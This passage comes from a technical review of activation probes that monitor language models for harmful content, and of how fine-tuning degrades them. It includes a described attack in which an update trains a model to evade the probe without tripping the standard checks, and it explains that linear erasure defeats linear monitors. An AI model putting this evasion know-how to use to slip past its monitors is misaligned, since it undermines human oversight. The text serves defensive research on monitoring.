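With 300 anchors, each case becomes a list of 300 angles, and the developer fits an ordinary linear probe to those lists. The main version, called global, joins the activations from many layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. A local version uses one layer.

Bakker and Louizos fitted such probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The frozen probes lost this much AUROC, in percentage points:

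| Model | Standard probe | Local anchored probe | Global anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The standard probes lost much more than Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, which had a median loss of 0.5 points on the same prompts. Good results on XSTest after one fine-tuning run therefore don't guarantee good results after another.

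A rotation that moves every activation leaves the angles between them unchanged, but an angle-based probe benefits from this only if its anchor activations are recomputed from the updated model. These tests kept the old anchors. Recomputing them helped the local probes on the 7B model but made the global probes worse in several settings. The global probes' advantage may come largely from combining six layers, since the standard and local probes each use only one. A standard probe fitted on the same six layers would be a fairer comparison.

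These tests also measured only AUROC, so an anchored probe may still need a threshold reset after an update. Unlike an ordinary frozen probe, an anchored probe can also run on a model with a different number of layers or dimensions. In tests on six models, probes carried over from another model detected unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the monitored model. The carried-over probes did worse on some newer models from other families, with AUROCs as low as 0.575.

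### Losses that these repairs leave in place

An update can hide one kind of harm from the probe while leaving its scores on benign prompts almost unchanged. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attacks cut recall by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the AUROC criteria or the benign-rate check. Resetting the threshold didn't restore the recall.

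Comparing recall on labelled harmful prompts before and after the update did reveal the attacks. Shire and Kim kept 47 to 99 of these prompts for each category, and the check flagged all eight of the strongest attacks that had cut recall by at least 10 points at both the old and the reset threshold. However, they designed the check after seeing the attacks' results and didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it. It can protect only the categories that the stored prompts cover.

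Linear erasure is harder to repair. LEACE leaves harmful and benign activations with the same mean m. Restandardisation and both realignment maps cannot separate the two means, because each is a linear map plus a constant and sends both to Am + c. LEACE's guarantee against linear probes therefore still holds on the data used to fit the eraser.

A nonlinear probe might still work if the classes differ in spread. Otherwise, the developer has to look for the signal at another layer or token position, or monitor the model's text instead.
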